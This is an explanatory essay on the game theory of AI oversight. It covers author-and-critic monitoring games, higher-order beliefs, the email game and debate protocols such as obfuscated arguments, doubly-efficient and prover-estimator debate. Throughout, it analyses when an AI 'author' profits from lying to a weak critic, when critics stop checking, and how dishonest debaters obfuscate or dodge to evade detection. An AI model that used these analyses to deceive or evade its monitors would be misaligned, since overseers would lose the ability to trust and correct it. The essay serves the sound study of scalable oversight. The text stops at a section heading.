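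In the mechanism with 100 ballots, suppose Reviewer 1 correctly thinks that the other two are rational, but wrongly thinks that each of them believes everyone else is irrational. Reviewer 1 still tells the truth in its opening report and in ballot 1. To rule out lying in ballot 2, it would have to be sure that the others tell the truth in ballot 1, which they would do only if they expected true opening reports from everyone else. This one mistake about the others' beliefs therefore leaves 99 of the 100 ballots unprotected against lying.

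The strategically simple mechanisms of Börgers and Li avoid this problem, because no one's best choice depends on their beliefs about other players' beliefs. But they don't protect against a wrong belief about the other player's preferences. For example, the seller who would accept 20 faces a price cap of 60 and a buyer who would pay at most 50. If she is convinced that the buyer would pay 55, she reasons correctly from that belief, asks for 55 and sells nothing.

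### Drawing the beliefs as a graph

The usual theory assumes common belief in rationality, so it cannot describe players who misjudge one another. Shi and Naumov replace that assumption with a graph. Each rational agent is a node, and an arrow from one agent to another means that the first believes the second is rational. A path from author to critic and back to author means that the author believes the critic believes the author is rational. Some nodes stand for *doxastic agents*, who exist only in another agent's beliefs, such as a foolish critic the author imagines when the real critic is careful.

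In each round of deletion, an agent uses what the agents its arrows point to worked out in the previous round, whether those agents are real or imaginary.

Shi and Naumov apply this to the three-player guessing game, where each player aims for two thirds of the average of the other two numbers. Two of the players are adults who assume that the third, a child, picks arbitrarily, so their guesses stay between 1 and 5. But the child is a brilliant reasoner. If it notices that the adults underrate it, it narrows its guess to between 1 and 3. If it doesn't notice, it reasons about two imaginary adults who treat it as an equal, and picks 1. If the real adults both pick 5, the child's target is 3⅓, so its guess of 1 misses by 2⅓, while a guess of 3 would have missed by ⅓. The child carried out more rounds of deletion than the adults, but the extra rounds moved its guess away from the target because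 it was reasoning about imaginary adults.

An author that dismisses the critic as irrational has no arrow to the critic in the graph, so it never reaches the round that rules out lying, however good the real critic is. Shi and Naumov also give an efficient algorithm that shrinks any such graph to a unique smallest version, which shows when two different patterns of belief lead to the same play.

The graphs take the players' preferences as given and vary only their beliefs about each other's rationality. They can therefore represent an author that thinks the critic is irrational, but not one that thinks the critic shares its goals, a limitation that matters for oversight.

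### The electronic mail game

The wrong beliefs so far have been fairly large, but even a tiny doubt, many layers up in what players believe about each other's beliefs, can determine what everybody does. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives a famous example in which two players face one of two coordination games and only one of them learns which. The version below takes its numbers from *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007), with two reviewers in place of the attackers.

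Each reviewer either challenges a suspicious piece of work or stays quiet. If both challenge, each earns θ, which measures how strong the case is. A reviewer who challenges alone earns θ − 1, and a quiet reviewer earns 0. When θ is 0.4 and both know it, both challenging is an equilibrium, and so is both staying quiet. Challenging is worthwhile if the other reviewer is more than 60% likely to join in.

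Now suppose that the case is strong (θ = 0.4) or weak (θ = −0.4) with equal probability, and only Reviewer 1 learns which. If it is strong, Reviewer 1's computer automatically sends a message to Reviewer 2's computer, which automatically confirms, and the first computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 50% chance of going missing, and the exchange stops when one does. Then the reviewers choose:

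1. If Reviewer 1 sees a weak case, it stays quiet, because a challenge loses at least 0.4 whatever the other does.
2. If Reviewer 2 has received nothing, either the case is weak (probability ½) or it is strong and the message went missing (probability ¼). So the case is weak with probability ⅔, and then Reviewer 1 is quiet and a challenge costs 1.4. Even if Reviewer 1 always challenged a strong case, Reviewer 2 would expect −0.8 from challenging. It stays quiet.
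3. If Reviewer 1 sees a strong case but gets no confirmation, either its message went missing (¼) or the confirmation did (⅛). With probability ⅔, then, Reviewer 2 has received nothing and stays quiet. Reviewer 1 can expect at best −0.27 from a challenge, so it stays quiet too.
4. If Reviewer 2 got the message but no reply to its confirmation, the odds are again two to one that the other reviewer is at the previous step, where it stays quiet. The same argument applies after every further message.

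After twenty messages, both reviewers know that the case is strong, know that the other knows, and so on through many layers, yet both stay quiet. A more reliable channel wouldn't change this. Even if only one message in a thousand went missing, a reviewer still waiting for a confirmation would think its own message was very slightly more likely to have been lost than the reply. It would therefore put the chance of the other joining in below 50%, and a challenge needs 60%.

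Weinstein and Yildiz then change only the weak case, replacing it with an overwhelming one (θ = 1.2) that is worth challenging even if the other reviewer stays silent. With messages that fail half the time, the chain of reasoning now leads everybody to challenge, because a reviewer who is two-thirds sure that the other will challenge expects 0.4 − 1 + 0.67, or about +0.07. A reviewer who has counted twenty messages in the first version holds the same beliefs through twenty layers as one who has counted twenty in the second, yet the only reasonable action is silence for the first and a challenge for the second. They differ only in the possibility at the far end of the chain, which both know to be false.

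Whether two players can coordinate depends heavily on how they receive information. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players symmetrically, and they can coordinate on the risky but better action as long as messages rarely fail. By the same logic, a developer would do better to announce the rules to both models through one channel than to tell only one model and let the two confirm the rules to each other.

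### The structure theorem

Weinstein and Yildiz proved that the e-mail game is typical. An action is *rationalizable* if it survives unlimited rounds of deletion. If a player has several rationalizable actions, then for each of those actions and any number of layers k, there is a second player whose first k layers of belief are almost identical to the first player's, but for whom that action is the only rationalizable one. It remains the only one if the second player's beliefs change slightly.

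The proof builds the second player from the bottom up. It starts with players for whom some action is dominant, such as a reviewer who knows that the case is overwhelming. It then takes a player who considers an action best because it expects a certain mix of actions from the opponent. The proof replaces each expected action with an opponent for whom that action is dominant, and leaves the player's beliefs about the payoffs unchanged. The player's best choice stays the same, but it now deduces what the opponent will do instead of guessing, so its other actions are eliminated in the second round. This player can then serve as the opponent in the next step, and each step moves the difference one layer higher.

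In the author-and-critic game without planted errors, no strategy is deleted, so both honesty and lying are rationalizable for the author. The theorem implies that there is an author with nearly the same beliefs for whom lying is the only reasonable strategy, and another for whom honesty is. A developer who had measured the models' beliefs through ten layers, with a little noise, couldn't tell which of these authors it had. Weinstein and Yildiz also show that any rule for choosing among the surviving outcomes, including any refinement of Nash equilibrium, makes no robust predictions beyond those that deletion alone makes.

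The theorem assumes a *richness condition*, under which every action of every player is strictly dominant for some possible payoff. The players needn't think such payoffs likely, but their shared assumptions mustn't exclude them. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, describes the condition as essentially relaxing all common knowledge about payoffs, and considers the resulting test unnecessarily demanding in many settings. A developer who writes and announces the rewards doesn't necessarily make AI oversight one of those settings, because the condition concerns what the models might care about. As long as an author can imagine a critic that prefers silence, perhaps because its real goals differ from its reward, the announcement doesn't exclude the troublesome payoffs.

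Weinstein and Yildiz also assume that there is no earlier stage from which everyone's beliefs can be derived. When there is one, and its probabilities are known, a researcher can often set the strange cases aside as unlikely. In the e-mail game, for example, the probability of a long exchange shrinks geometrically with its length. A training run is somewhat similar, because the developer controls the distribution of tasks. But a deployed model's beliefs about an unfamiliar model from another company have no such known origin.

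### Why short chains are safer

The theorem matters when several actions survive deletion. If only one survives, slight changes in belief leave it in place. Which actions survive k rounds of deletion depends only on the first k layers of belief, as Weinstein and Yildiz note, citing earlier work by Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris. The first layer is a player's belief about payoffs, and the second is its belief about the other player's belief about payoffs.

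With planted errors in 30% of outputs, only one outcome remains after two rounds. Everything from the third layer up can then be arbitrary. The first two layers can also contain some error, since the outcome holds even if the author thinks the critic is more likely than not to be an ally. The mechanism with 100 ballots also leaves a single outcome, so it withstands small enough changes. But those changes must be small across 101 layers, and nobody knows how to measure even the third.

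Mistaken beliefs about the other players can matter less when choices come in degrees. In *Impact of Higher-Order Uncertainty* (2007), Weinstein and Yildiz study games in which a player responds to a change in the actions it expects from others by changing its own action by only a fraction b of that amount. Beliefs above layer k can then shift the player's action by at most a constant times b to the power k. In their example, two firms choose how much to produce and b is ½, so layers beyond the fifth can account for at most 1/32 of the possible range. At b = 0.9, it takes 22 layers to bring the error below a tenth. When players overreact to one another, with b above 1, each further layer matters more than the last.

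The forgiving case might include an author that chooses how carefully to work and a critic that chooses how hard to look. It doesn't include a choice between lying and honesty, because the author switches abruptly from one to the other when its estimate crosses 25%.

### What is known about language models' beliefs

All of this applies to real models only if their beliefs about other agents are stable enough to reason from. For example, the author's estimate of the critic's catch rate is stable if it doesn't move from 60% to 20% when the developer rewords the task. The author's estimates are also calibrated if critics it rates at 60% catch about 60% of its lies.

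*An Economy of AI Agents*, a September 2025 survey by Hadfield and Koh, found relatively little work on whether AI systems have stable or calibrated beliefs, how they update them, or what they believe about others' beliefs. The related evidence it cites is mixed. Several experiments found that language models choose as if they were maximising expected utility, but Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell challenged the idea that the models' preferences are stable. In bargaining experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that some AI agents could obtain much better deals than others, so an agent that judged its opponent by its own ability would often be wrong. In tests of economic reasoning in strategic settings, the best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 33% better than guessing. That model is now far out of date, and solving a textbook game is a different skill from judging a particular opponent.

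The author-and-critic game suggests a way to measure such a belief from behaviour. An experimenter can tell the author that the critic's catch rate is 10%, then 20%, and so on, and record the rate at which the author switches from lying to honesty. It should switch at 25%. If it switches at 40%, it may be discounting the rate it was told, or it may care only half as much about the penalty as the game's payoffs assume. The switching point alone can't separate the two explanations, though repeating the test with reworded instructions would at least show whether the point stays the same.

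Researchers still need to work out how to define ability. UK AISI's open problems include how to model one system being "more capable" than another, and whether debate would have different equilibria if researchers modelled bounded rationality as something other than a limit on computation.

### When experience corrects the mistake

An author that underestimates the critic will lie, and the lies that get caught are evidence that its estimate is too low. Suppose it is as confident in its 20% estimate as if it had seen the critic catch 20 lies out of 100. The critic really catches 60%, so after about 15 lies the author's running estimate passes 25%, and it stops lying. A neural network doesn't keep a tally like this, but any learner that responds to its losses will shift in the same direction. An author that mistakes the critic for an ally gets the same evidence, but if it is sure enough, it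 may dismiss each caught lie as an accident.

Once the author stops lying, it stops learning how often lies are caught, so its estimate of that chance stays just above 25%, far below the true rate. This error is harmless until the stakes change. If the gain from an undetected lie rises from 1 to 2, the threshold for lying rises to 40%, and the author starts lying again because its estimate is now below the threshold.

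An author that overestimates the critic never lies, so it never learns that it could get away with lying. Its mistake is *self-confirming*, because the behaviour it causes produces no evidence against it. Fortunately, mistakes that lead to honesty can last, while those that lead to lies tend to expose themselves. Training weakens this advantage, because learning algorithms deliberately try actions that look bad. If an author believes in a 60% catch rate as firmly as if it had watched 100 lies, but the true rate is 10%, it would need about 234 experimental lies before lying looked worthwhile. If it experiments on 1% of its outputs, that would take about 23,400 outputs.

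Critics can make self-confirming mistakes too, and these are worse. In the game without planted errors, a critic that thinks the author lies less than 25% of the time doesn't check, so it never discovers the lies. Planted errors are meant to keep it checking, but an unlucky critic may still stop. If the author is honest, each check has a 0.18 probability of finding a planted error, so about one critic in seven will find nothing in its first ten checks and lose 3 points. If it stops then, it never learns that checking gains points on average. The average gain of 0.06 points per check is also too small to notice quickly, which is a reason to set the reward for finding planted errors above the minimum needed to make checking worthwhile.

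Something similar seems to happen to trading algorithms. Hadfield and Koh describe simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which random noise penalises an algorithm for trading aggressively. It drops that strategy and doesn't return to it, and all the algorithms end up trading cautiously, as if they had agreed to. For algorithms that set prices, Abada and Lambin found that forced exploration pushes prices back towards the competitive level. A critic could similarly be made to check a fixed share of outputs, regardless of what it expects to gain. Forcing the author to explore would be less welcome, because it would show the author that a weak critic is weaker than it seemed.

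Experience is also a poor guide when the opponent is changing. Garrido-Merchán points out that a learner can treat the other agents as part of a fixed environment if they are frozen, but not if all of them are learning at once. An author that has learned to expect a 60% catch rate from a critic will be wrong as soon as training makes the critic less thorough or the author's own lies harder to find. Repeating the game does not by itself avoid the problem posed by the structure theorem. In *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, Weinstein and Yildiz show that in a repeated game, slight changes to the players' beliefs can make almost any outcome the only rationalizable one, provided the outcome is feasible and gives each player at least what it could secure alone.

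A developer can measure the critic's catch rate on errors it planted and tell both models the result, instead of waiting for them to learn it. If the critic catches 60% of the errors, an author that expected 20% finds this out before it has told any lies. But if the critic catches only 10%, the author would learn that lying is worthwhile. The developer could publish only high rates, but an author that understood this policy would infer from silence that the rate was low.

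## Does the honest side win a debate between able debaters?

In the author-and-critic game, the critic's 60% catch rate was an assumption. Debate protocols are designed to bring that rate close to 100%, even on work the judge could never check alone. To see when they can do this, suppose for now that both debaters are able, neither misjudges the other, and each wants only to win.

### The 2018 game

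In the zero-sum debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed, each agent first states an answer, as Alice and Bob did with Alaska and Bali. The agents then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. At the end, the judge might be told to pick the agent who said "the most useful true thing".

The proposal by Irving and colleagues rests on their central claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat this as an empirical question whose answer could vary by topic and judge.

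The honest side benefits from a rule that an agent needs to refute only one of its opponent's points to win, so a liar has to defend every statement successfully. The rule also keeps debates short, since the agents argue about the most contentious point and ignore the rest. Competitive human debaters, by contrast, lose marks for leaving any argument unanswered.

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole image, and the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. One player argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels and couldn't lie about them. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the players chose the six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time, even though the liar counted as winning if any of the nine wrong digits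 would have worked. If the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, the honest player won only 74.4% of the time. The players chose pixels by searching ahead with full access to the judge, so these figures approximate skilled play and not what trained agents would do.

### Why a weak judge can settle hard questions

To find out how far debate could extend the range of questions a judge can decide, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*. Its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, n. When n is 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million, which is easy for a computer. An exponential algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which is too many to be practical.

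Such a judge can answer the questions in the class P on its own. With one helper, it can also confirm answers to questions in NP, where a solution may be hard to find but is easy to check. For example, it may be hard to find a route through 1,000 towns that is shorter than 5,000 km, but if Alice supplies one, the judge only has to add up the distances.

A second agent extends this, because Alice can now claim that some plan works against every objection, and Bob gets to choose the objection. Each additional move allows another layer of "there is a reply to every reply". If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

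The proof relies on a textbook theorem that any PSPACE problem can be rewritten as a statement of the form "there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ …, such that H holds", where H is a polynomial-time check. Alice picks the values that follow "there is", Bob picks the values that follow "for every", and the judge runs H at the end. If the statement is true, Alice can always win because she has a good choice whatever Bob picks. If it is false, Bob can always win. When both play optimally, the winner therefore shows whether the statement is true.

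Counting primes shows how this works in practice. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims that there are seven. The debate could go as follows:

1. Alice has to divide her total between the two halves of the range. She says that there are four primes below 8, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, which is false.
2. Bob challenges the upper half. Alice says that it has one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15.
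3. Bob challenges 12 to 15. Alice says that there is one prime in 12 and 13, and one in 14 and 15.
4. Bob challenges 14 and 15. Alice has to name one of them as prime, and says 15.
5. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

Each challenge halves the range, so exposing a false count of the primes below 2²⁰⁰ would take only 200 challenges. The judge adds, subtracts and tests whether a single number is prime. Bob has much more to do, because he needs the true count for each half to know which one to challenge. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2¹⁰⁰ (roughly 10³⁰) steps for numbers of this size.

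The theorem permits this because it places no limit on the debaters' computing power. It also assumes that they play optimally and that the judge runs H without error. Irving and colleagues therefore offer the result as an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE. Human judges, for example, tend to rate an argument by whether they already believed its conclusion, which a polynomial-time algorithm doesn't do. Real debaters may also be unevenly matched. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may tell lies that he can't refute, so Irving and colleagues suggest using the same network for both.

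### When debaters can only reveal facts

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a simpler game called *feature debate*. The debaters know every fact about the world, and the judge knows only how likely each fact is. Each debater gives an answer between 0 and 1, then they take turns revealing up to N facts each. They have no reason to lie, because the judge can check a fact and penalise a lie. The judge updates on each fact and gives the higher payoff to the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief.

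If each debater can reveal N facts and the correct answer depends on at most N, optimal debaters tell the truth, because either could reveal all the relevant facts alone. If it depends on even one more fact, the debate's answer can be almost completely wrong.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two debaters are asked whether all eleven modules of a program are secure. All eleven are secure, but the judge knows that usually only 10% of modules are, and each debater can reveal only ten facts. The honest debater reveals ten secure modules, while the opponent reveals only irrelevant facts. The judge still hasn't seen one module, and so believes there is a 10% chance that the whole program is secure. Both debaters therefore do best to answer 10%, although the truth is 100%. Kovařík and Carey call this kind of question *unfair*, because one side needs more arguments than the other.

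They also describe *unstable* debates. If the question is whether the number of insecure modules is odd, a single unseen module can reverse the answer. A judge who expects nearly all modules to be secure will swing between near-certainty that the number is even and near-certainty that it is odd each time someone reveals an insecure one. In other debates, a dishonest debater can stall with *distracting evidence*. For example, it might reveal a payment to an unknown account, forcing the honest debater to spend a turn showing that the account belongs to the payroll company.

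Kovařík and Carey show that if changing who speaks last makes a large difference to the payoffs, the debate is probably far from the truth. But a small difference doesn't mean the debate is close to the truth. With the eleven modules, the order makes no difference, yet the judge ends up 90 percentage points from the truth.

Debate works better when each fact is independent evidence, as when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car. Each debater then reveals its strongest evidence first, and there is only one optimal answer. That answer can still be wrong if one side's case consists of many weak points. Suppose three pieces of evidence each multiply the odds against a claim by 4, while thirty pieces each multiply the odds in its favour by 1.5. Starting from even odds, all the evidence together favours the claim by about 3,000 to 1. But if each side shows only its best three pieces, the judge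 puts the odds at 19 to 1 against the claim.

The error shrinks quickly if most of the answer depends on a few facts. In one version, each fact matters half as much as the one before, and the debaters reveal the facts one binary digit at a time. After 100 rounds, the error is at most about a thousandth of the amount by which the answer could vary.

Many of these failures occur because the debaters can't make broader claims. In the prime-counting debate, Alice had to commit to totals for whole ranges. Likewise, if she had to say whether the number of insecure modules is odd among the first five and among the last six, Bob could challenge whichever half she got wrong. If she claims that all eleven modules are secure, the judge can accept this unless Bob names an insecure one. Kovařík and Carey suspect that such high-level claims are critical for debate to succeed, though their model leaves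 them out.

This shifts the burden onto Bob, because the judge now believes whatever Bob doesn't successfully challenge. That is safe only if Bob can find the flaw and the judge can tell a real flaw from a fake one.

### If every rebuttal has a rebuttal

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski considers a judge who can't reliably tell good arguments from bad ones. He assumes that every bad argument has a *defeater*, an honest explanation of what is wrong with it that would convince the judge. But a good argument may also have a false rebuttal that sounds just as convincing. If so, the debaters can keep rebutting each other indefinitely, and whoever speaks last wins.

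Under win-or-lose scoring, a debater who has run out of honest replies might as well try a dishonest one, in case the debate ends before the opponent can answer. Demski therefore proposed scoring every turn. A debater earns 1 point for a convincing rebuttal and loses 2 points when the opponent rebuts it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the debate ends after each turn, and an honest opponent always answers a false rebuttal if the debate continues. The false rebuttal then earns 1 point and has a 90% chance of losing 2, for an average of −0.8, so the debater does better to concede. With a penalty of only 1 point, the average would be +0.1, and lying would be the better choice.

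With this scoring, honesty is an equilibrium, because each debater expects the other to punish lies and accept true statements. Demski acknowledged that there might be other equilibria. True statements may be no safer than false ones against an opponent who attacks everything.

Rohin Shah replied in the comments that win-or-lose scoring already has an honest equilibrium, and that the important question is whether the dishonest debater eventually runs out of false rebuttals. If that always happens before the debate ends, the honest debater gets the last word and wins, so honesty is the only equilibrium. If it never happens, dishonesty is also an equilibrium.

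Shah also pointed out a problem with Demski's scoring. If the first speaker lies, the second can earn 1 point by exposing the lie but then risks losing 2 points to a false rebuttal. If that loss is more likely than not, the second speaker does better to stay silent, leaving the lie unchallenged. Shah argued that if every argument has a convincing rebuttal, no scoring rule based on the judge's verdicts can make honesty the only equilibrium, because nothing within the game distinguishes true statements from false ones.

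Demski accepted this and added a note to his post conceding that he had given little reason to prefer his scoring rule. He still thought that false rebuttals might be harder to find than true ones, even if they always exist. Training might then settle on honesty because the agents never discover how to lie well. But he recognised that this argument was about training rather than equilibrium, and that it would be hard to become confident in its assumptions.

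They also disagreed about whether Bob has to attack a specific step in Alice's argument. Shah's case for honesty assumed that he does. Demski imagined one player deriving 2 + 2 = 4 from a few simple sums, while the other ignores those sums and derives 2 + 2 = 5 from the claim that 2 + 3 = 6. Each can say that the other must have made a mistake, without saying where. Shah suggested making the debaters explore both arguments, which doubles the work. That works here because anyone can see that 2 + 3 isn't 6, but it doesn't help if the mistake is in an argument too large to search.

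### Flaws that nobody can find

Researchers met this problem in experiments at OpenAI in 2019, when people debated tricky physics questions before judges who knew less physics (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*). Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from the weak parts of their arguments. The researchers then made each round focus on one disputed claim, but dishonest debaters exploited ambiguous wording and later said they had meant whatever was convenient.

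To stop this, Barnes and colleagues introduced *cross-examination*. A debater can question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate, which has no access to anything said since. If the copy's answers contradict what the opponent says now, the debater can show this to the judge. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could play the copy.

Cross-examination didn't help with arguments that were too big for either debater to understand fully. Barnes and Christiano named this the *obfuscated arguments problem* in *Debate update* and illustrated it with an example about prime factors.

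Start with a small number. Alice falsely claims that 8,051 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor no larger than 89, so she splits her claim in two:

- No number from 2 to 45 divides 8,051.
- No number from 46 to 89 divides 8,051.

Bob knows that 8,051 is 83 × 97, so he challenges the second sub-claim. Alice splits it again, and Bob keeps challenging the half that contains 83. After at most seven splits, Alice has to claim that 83 doesn't divide 8,051. The judge does the division, and Bob wins.

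Bob's task is harder if 8,051 is replaced with a 617-digit product of two huge, secret primes. He can still be certain that Alice is wrong, because fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. Alice splits the range as before, at a point that makes each half equally likely to contain the smaller factor. Exactly one of her two sub-claims is false, but neither debater knows which. If Bob could always tell which one was false, he could find the factors, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time.

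Bob can only guess which sub-claim to follow. After 20 splits, there are 1,048,576 sub-claims, one of them false, so he has about a one-in-a-million chance of having followed the false one. He would still need roughly a thousand more splits before the judge could settle the matter with a single division. Checking sub-claims at random hardly helps. The author in our earlier game lies whenever its chance of being caught is below 25%, so the judge would have to check more than 262,000 of the million sub-claims to deter it.

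The judge can't reject every argument like this, because an honest one can look the same. Suppose Alice gives a correct argument with a million steps, and a dishonest Bob says it must contain a mistake that he can't find. In both debates, the judge sees a long argument, an opponent who objects to it as a whole, and a sample of steps that look fine. If the judge sides with the debater who made the argument, obfuscated lies win, so the protocol isn't sound. If the judge sides with the opponent, true claims with long arguments lose, so it isn't complete.

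Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example itself would defeat debate. Bob could explain that factoring is hard, so the judge can infer little from his failure to find a factor. They worry more about arguments whose difficulty he can't explain, and report that they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying.

A debater can use their method to defend almost any false claim F. The debater picks a related statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then claims both A and "if A, then F". If A is false, the first sub-claim is wrong, and if A is true, the second is. The debater can split each sub-claim again in a similar way, until any particular one is very unlikely to be false.

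This greatly weakens the PSPACE result. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can trust roughly only what that debater could verify by working through the whole argument. That is the complexity class MA, in which a polynomial-time checker that can use randomness verifies a written proof. They point out that experts can justifiably be 90% confident of many things they couldn't prove to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time.

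An exception is an argument that remains correct unless many of its steps are wrong, because if it fails, random checks would quickly find a mistake. Prover-estimator debate and the 2026 protocol of Li and colleagues both rely on this kind of stability.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Another way to avoid obfuscation is to stop Alice from choosing how to break up the argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) has the debaters follow a procedure that everyone knows in advance. The honest debater must be able to carry it out in polynomial time, but the protocol has to work even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. It is called doubly efficient because both the honest debater and the judge can work efficiently.

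In the simplest version, every step is either a mechanical operation or a question with a fixed human answer. The protocol has three steps:

1. Alice writes out every step of the procedure and its result.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and to the earlier results that it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those parts. If the step is right, Alice wins, and if it is wrong, Bob wins.

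If Alice has done the work correctly, Bob has no wrong step to point to. If her final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by carrying out the procedure himself. For a procedure with T steps, each honest debater does work proportional to about T log T, only slightly more than solving the problem without a debate. The judge needs at most one human judgment, however many steps the procedure has.

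In the factoring example, the procedure could be one of the fast tests for primes. Alice would have to write out the test, and Bob could rerun it and point to her first mistake. She couldn't divide the range of possible factors instead, because that isn't the agreed procedure.

#### When people disagree

Human judgments usually vary from person to person. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and part of the procedure is to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. Some reviewers might think that a particular study is flawed, and others might not. For each such judgment, the protocol works like this:

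1. Alice states the probability that a randomly chosen person would call the study flawed, say 75%.
2. Alice gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a copy of Bob, and Bob gets one from a copy of Alice. Say the numbers are 0.62 and 0.81.
3. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, which leaves 0.43. Because this is below 0.75, the procedure treats the study as flawed and continues.
4. If Bob thinks that the 75% was wrong, he stops the debate. The judge then puts that one question to a sample of people. If the share who call the study flawed is close enough to 75%, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob does.
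5. If Bob never stops the debate, the procedure's final answer stands.

Cross-examination makes the random draw fair. The copies can't communicate, so neither debater can choose its number in response to the other's. If at least one of the two numbers is truly random, the result is too.

Alice could still cheat by misstating every probability by too little for the judge to detect. Over a long procedure, these errors might change the final answer. The theorem therefore requires the procedure to be *K-Lipschitz*. If each probability changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer must change by less than K points.

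Suppose the procedure depends on 1,000 people's yes-or-no answers. If it estimates the share who say yes, an error of one percentage point in each person's probability of saying yes changes the estimate by at most one point. If it determines whether the number who say yes is odd, the same errors can make the result essentially random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that a question this sensitive to small errors is almost meaningless, since nobody could measure human opinion precisely enough to answer it.

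The number of human judgments grows with K² but not with the length of the procedure. Even K = 1 requires about 20 million answers to the one disputed question with the published protocol's constants, because the judge has to detect an error of about a sixth of a percentage point. A tighter analysis could probably reduce this a lot, though an ordinary opinion poll would need around 260,000 people to estimate a 75% figure that precisely. The protocol therefore saves human effort only on very long tasks, unless someone can improve the constants.

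The honest side is guaranteed at least a 60% chance of winning. Repeating the debate 101 times and taking the majority result raises this to about 98%, but may require 101 times as many human judgments.

#### What the guarantee leaves out

An honest Alice doesn't need to know anything about Bob, because the 60% holds against every opponent. A dishonest Alice, however, loses only if Bob reruns the procedure and finds her mistake. The theorem shows that he *can* catch her, but a developer still has to give him a reason to keep checking, as in the author-and-critic game.

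The protocol also applies only when somebody could write out the whole argument and a person with enough patience could check it. In another version, Alice proposes her own plan for answering the caffeine question instead of receiving a procedure from the user, and the debate also covers her step-by-step justification of the plan. But an answer that a model reaches through learned intuition may have no written justification of manageable length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether any protocol could handle such answers while giving the honest debater an efficient strategy.

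They also assume that both debaters can predict human judgments very accurately, and that those judgments are the standard of truth. The protocol can handle random disagreement between people, but not mistakes they share. If 75% of reviewers would call a sound study flawed, Alice wins by saying 75%, and the protocol excludes the study.

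## Can honesty be made the best strategy whatever the opponent does?

Doubly-efficient debate prevents obfuscated arguments, but only when Alice can write out her full justification. Two later protocols once again allow Alice to split her claim into sub-claims, and they protect Bob when he can't find the false one. In the first, Bob only has to be suitably uncertain about the sub-claims. In the second, Alice loses if her argument is too fragile, and otherwise Bob checks it at random.

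### Betting on Bob's errors

The first is prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025. Bob says how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, and Alice earns points by showing where his estimates are wrong:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw then gives yes or no with that probability, and Alice earns a small opening reward if it matches her answer.
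2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into sub-claims. An agreed rule determines whether the claim is true, given which sub-claims are true.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. A second random draw picks one combination using Bob's probabilities, and the rule turns it into a result, 1 for true or 0 for false. If Alice said "too low", she earns the result minus Bob's earlier estimate, multiplied by the stake for that round. If she said "too high", she earns the negative of that, and if she said "about right", she earns nothing.
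5. Alice picks one sub-claim to pursue, and they return to step 2 with Bob's estimate for that sub-claim.
6. After d splits, a human judge decides the remaining sub-claim. The judge's answer replaces the random result in step 4.

Bob receives the negative of Alice's total. The stake is 1 in the last round and is divided by ρ for each earlier round, back to the opening reward of 1/ρ^(d+1). The developer chooses ρ, which might be 4.

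The factoring example shows how this protects Bob. Alice falsely claims that a huge number is prime. In a scaled-down version, she splits the possible factors into ten ranges, splits one of those into ten, and then splits one of the resulting ranges into ten. One of the 1,000 possible smallest ranges contains a factor, but neither debater knows which.

Bob can tell from a quick test that the number isn't prime, so he starts by giving the main claim a 0% chance of being true. After the first split, he says that exactly one of the ten sub-claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This agrees with his 0%, because one false sub-claim makes the main claim false, but it gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true. His estimate for each sub-claim rises to 99% after the second split and 99.9% after the third. If Alice calls the 99.9% too low, she gains 0.001 in 999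 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, so she gains nothing on average. If Bob had needed to find the false range, she would have won 999 times out of 1,000.

In general, Bob needs estimates that Alice can't tell apart from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such estimates exist. They start Bob with uniform guesses and, whenever they find a way Alice could profit from the guesses, adjust them to remove it. A standard result about this kind of step-by-step correction (online gradient descent) limits how many adjustments Bob can need.

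Nobody could run this procedure, because each nudge uses the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists and puts an upper bound on the size he needs to be, but a developer would still have to find him by training. The bound can also be very large. It includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims per split, and this factor is about a billion when q is 10. Bob might be much smaller in practice, since the bound covers the worst case.

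### Honest arguments have to be stable

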